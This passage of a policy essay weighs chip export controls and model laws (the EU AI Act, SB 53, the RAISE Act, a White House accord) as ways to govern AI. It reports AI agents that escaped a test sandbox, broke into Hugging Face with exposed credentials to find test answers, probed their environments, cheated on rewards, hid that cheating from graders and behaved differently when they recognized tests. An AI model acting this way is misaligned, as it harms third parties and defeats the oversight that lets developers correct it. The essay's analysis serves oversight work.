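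Release dates can't settle the question either, because China has never been without American chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared before the United States restricted large chip rentals abroad. In November 2026 Washington acted against smuggled and rented chips, and American developers tried to block distillation. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) sees the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. If he is right, models that Chinese companies train during 2027 should lag further behind.

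Critics of the controls argue that they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. The best-known critic is Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, loses sales to the controls. In 2025 he said that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025) quote him in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* and agree that Chinese hardware was improving, but not that it was about to overtake the West's. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when Washington has licensed them, and that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. Huawei would have struggled to find such a large customer if Nvidia's best chips had been freely available.

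The controls on chips probably increased demand for Huawei's products, but the controls on chip-making machines limit how much of that demand Huawei can meet. The DeepSeek order would equal about 80,000 H100s at the speed Somala and Bye give for the Ascend 950, roughly what Horinger already has. The government's reported target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030 would equal 9.8 million H100s if measured in 16-bit operations, about half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so some of this growth would have happened anyway.

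Selling China more chips would take business from Huawei but immediately give Chinese developers more computing power. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that allowing H200 sales helps Chinese companies train leading models in the short term. A government worried about Chinese models over the next two years would therefore keep the controls, while one worried about Chinese chips in the 2030s has more reason to hesitate before doing so.

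### Models that anyone can run

Chip controls may hinder Chinese developers, but they have little effect on people who use the finished models. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion parameters take up 4 bits each, the file is 1.5 terabytes. That fits in the memory of a single server with eight B300s, which uses about 16 kilowatts. One server is far below the threshold in the November rule on renting chips abroad and the megawatt limits that American towns have set, and it is far too small to detect by satellite.

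People who don't own a server can rent one, or pay a company that already hosts the model. SemiAnalysis reports that one independent host of open-weight models, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. A provider can refuse a customer, but others offer the same model. Models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards need even less equipment, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that they matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

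These models can have dangerous capabilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes for the Firefox browser to attack users who had not yet received them. It produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. At a typical rent of $3 an hour for an H100, $1,000 rents an eight-chip server for less than two days. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety group. Even if it had refused them all, anyone with the weights could have retrained it to comply.

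Slowing Chinese developers would delay open-weight models, though perhaps not by much. Without the Chinese models, the best open-weight model on December 3 would have been Amazon's Ergo, which was only 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. Export controls do not stop American companies from publishing weights.

Moonshot took one precaution with the model itself by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to an October 2026 report in The Next Web. The safeguard is part of the model, so it works on a rented server in Frankfurt as well as on Moonshot's own machines. But the previous Kimi model scored 33%, so the new one is still much better at hacking. Someone with a collection of hacking examples and a few rented servers could try to train the model on what Moonshot left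 out.

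## Rules on the models themselves

Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data by choice. Developers in Europe and the United States increasingly have to take such precautions, or at least publish the ones they take, because the European Union, California and New York have passed laws about AI models. Six large American companies have also signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. These rules concern what a model can do and how it behaves, unlike export licenses and building permits. They are harder to check because developers hold most of the evidence.

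### What the rules require

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must keep technical documentation up to date and give information to businesses that build on the model, according to Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act*. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to reduce the risks they find, to protect the models from theft and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

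California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law sets no standard for how good the framework must be, so a developer can comply with a weak one.

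New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles the California law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, dates from September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
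2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent board committee that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
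| SB 53, California | Models above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same as California | State financial regulator and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Auditors the companies hire | None |

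The American fines are small compared with the cost of training a large model. Renting enough H100s for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $240 million at $3 an hour per chip, and California's maximum fine for one violation is less than half a percent of that.

### Who checks

The European Commission has had the strongest powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine companies for misleading answers or for refusing access (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A request for access can extend to source code (Article 92, as published by the Future of Life Institute). A regulation in force since August 10 sets out the procedure, including how the Commission appoints independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

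The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients and that the EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

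The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

California depends more on outsiders to compare what a company published with what it did. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this. The group could make its case only because OpenAI had published a framework, but it could not see the internal tests that might have settled the dispute.

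In December the Accord's signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the 31st, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

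Two other federal arrangements are also voluntary. A June 2 executive order lets developers submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release (PPC Land (2026)). CAISI, the government's AI testing center, already had early-access agreements with several developers, according to EY. In September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework behind the June order (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)), because outsiders could not judge a review whose terms were confidential.

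### Washington's attempt to override the states

The Trump administration prefers a single national policy to the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

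AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarizes a White House proposal that asks Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was not law in July 2026. Supporters argue that developers should not have to follow 50 different rulebooks. That worry is reasonable in general, but developers of the largest models face two similar rulebooks, because New York amended its law to resemble California's. If Congress overrode both without adding duties of its own, the main federal check on those models would be an agreement that carries no penalty.

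### Why the laws count FLOP

The three laws regulate models but use training compute to decide which ones to cover. Besides its 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, the EU has guidelines that treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

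Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, before anyone can test the model. It also identifies companies that can afford to comply, since anyone who spends $240 million on a training run can pay for safety tests. A cloud provider's chip-hours offer a rough check on what the developer reports. At any given time, models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, and a model has to be able to write working attack software before it can help anyone use it.

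The connection with capability weakens over time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result threefold a year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 needed only a ninth as much, about 1.1 × 10^24, when the Commission gained its powers two years later. DeepSeek's V3 shows how much a developer can do below the line. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each token used 37 billion of the model's parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as generating an answer, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter:

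14.8 × 10^12 × 37 × 10^9 × 6 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold, yet the model rivaled the best American ones on many tests when it came out in December 2024.

Developers can also stay under a limit on purpose. *Beyond Training* lists techniques that other researchers have identified, including adapting a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and expanding a model after training. It concludes that thresholds are useful for a first screening but not as a system of regulation. The EU partly addresses this weakness by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and letting a developer argue that a model above it is not one. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the state's definition.

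Even an accurate threshold would measure only the size of a model, which says little about whether it follows instructions or cheats.

### What tests can show

Studying the model's behavior is the only way to find that out. OpenAI's report on a break-in by its own models in July 2026 describes examples from their training. In one, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had to recreate software that it could try out but not see. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the software, and received a reward that made it more likely to cheat again.

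Developers can find such cases because these models write out their reasoning as they work. When OpenAI reviewed those records, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the break-in. Agents had also learned to probe the computers they ran on, especially when expected tools were missing. Counting OpenAI's chips or measuring its electricity use would not have revealed either change.

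Tests can also show what makes misbehavior more likely. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the more time an agent had to reason, the more likely it was to start probing its test environment, so stopping a test early would have made the model look better behaved.

Such evidence can lead a developer to stop using a model. On July 25 OpenAI halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the break-in, and of models derived from it. The decision was fairly easy because the model was not a product, and stopping one that customers pay for would cost far more. Still, export licenses and power meters would not have given anyone a reason to stop OpenAI's model.

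### Why a good result may mislead

Rare failures are expensive to rule out. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure:

ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

That calculation assumes that the test resembles real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported signs in 2025 that their models recognized tests. After the break-in, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems outside its task could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions the company uses in its products. A good result therefore applies to a model in a particular setup, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can change that setup.

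A law that required developers to keep records of training could still leave them with unsafe models, because problems in the records may go unnoticed. OpenAI found the rise in cheating by going back over millions of records after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

Most outside testing also needs the developer's consent. An evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, sees the versions a company provides, for as long as the company allows. CAISI's early access depends on voluntary agreements, and the Accord's signatories choose their own auditors.

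Employees may know of problems that an evaluator never sees, but California's whistleblower protection may not help them tell the evaluator. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator. The EU is in a stronger position because the Commission can demand access without an invitation, and its AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

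### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they escaped through a service that supplied them with software packages.

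Of the two models involved, a research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI was selling to customers, played a smaller part.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks and used login details that people had left exposed on the internet to get into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

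| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs have reached the internet through the package service; around this time a team notices forbidden access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test; they decide not to stop it |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of the package service and shut it down |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 9 | An agent gets around the network controls and reaches the internet |
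| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own tests and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role |

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The public learned much of the story from the victim, Hugging Face. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compares Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's short early account. OpenAI later published a detailed technical report and brought in the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior.

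### What infrastructure controls would have done

Most of the controls in the earlier sections would have had no effect on the breach. OpenAI is an American company that can use American chips without an export license. Its cloud providers' bills would have shown ordinary chip use. A treaty inspector would have found nothing odd about the size of the research model, because OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A cap on training compute could have prevented the breach only if it had been low enough to ban a product that OpenAI was already selling.

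A power to cut off the models' computing would have come too late to stop the intrusion, which ended on July 13, a week before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Until OpenAI knew, no provider or regulator had a reason to act. Members of Congress nevertheless cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The act would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). This ability could help in a longer emergency.

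Recording the traffic that left the test environment, much as the treaty device fingerprints a data center's connections, might have helped investigators trace the attack sooner. But it would not have blocked the agents' messages, and a fingerprint alone doesn't show whether a message is an attack.

Physically isolating the test machines from the internet, including indirect connections through other services, would probably have worked, because the agents could not then have reached Hugging Face. An inspector can check cables and network equipment much more easily than a model's intentions. OpenAI later did something similar by removing the package service from these environments and initially blocking all their outgoing connections. Isolation makes more work for researchers, who have to copy in every piece of software a test needs.

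### What model rules would have done

The AI Act's duties were already in force in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2. It is also unclear whether they covered the model that did most of the damage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers think this exemption covers testing. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which did less damage but was already on sale.

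The Commission is investigating OpenAI over the breach and Anthropic over models that gained access to outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Formal proceedings could open as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

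The rules did little to inform governments at the time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. If the code of practice covered the incident, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning of its models' involvement, which gave it until July 25.

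California's deadline would have been August 4, but only if the breach counted as a critical safety incident. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, so the breach was arguably reportable, though a company's lawyers could argue that it wasn't. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23 if the RAISE Act had been in force and had covered the breach.

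The Accord comes closest to addressing the problem, probably because its drafters knew about it. Under its terms, companies should keep models from hacking other systems during training as well as after release, so it also covers models that are never sold. An auditor who read OpenAI's incident records from June 27 and July 5 would have had good reason to object when the tests resumed on July 7. But the Accord doesn't give auditors the power to stop a test, and OpenAI's leaders could have overruled the objection.

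A duty to stop testing after a containment failure until someone independent had checked the repair might have prevented the breach, but none of the four sets of rules clearly imposes one. OpenAI had the evidence needed to enforce such a duty in its security alerts and its records of the agents' actions and reasoning. It later ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's risky actions, on a sample of those records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had been using that reviewer in its products but not in the tests.
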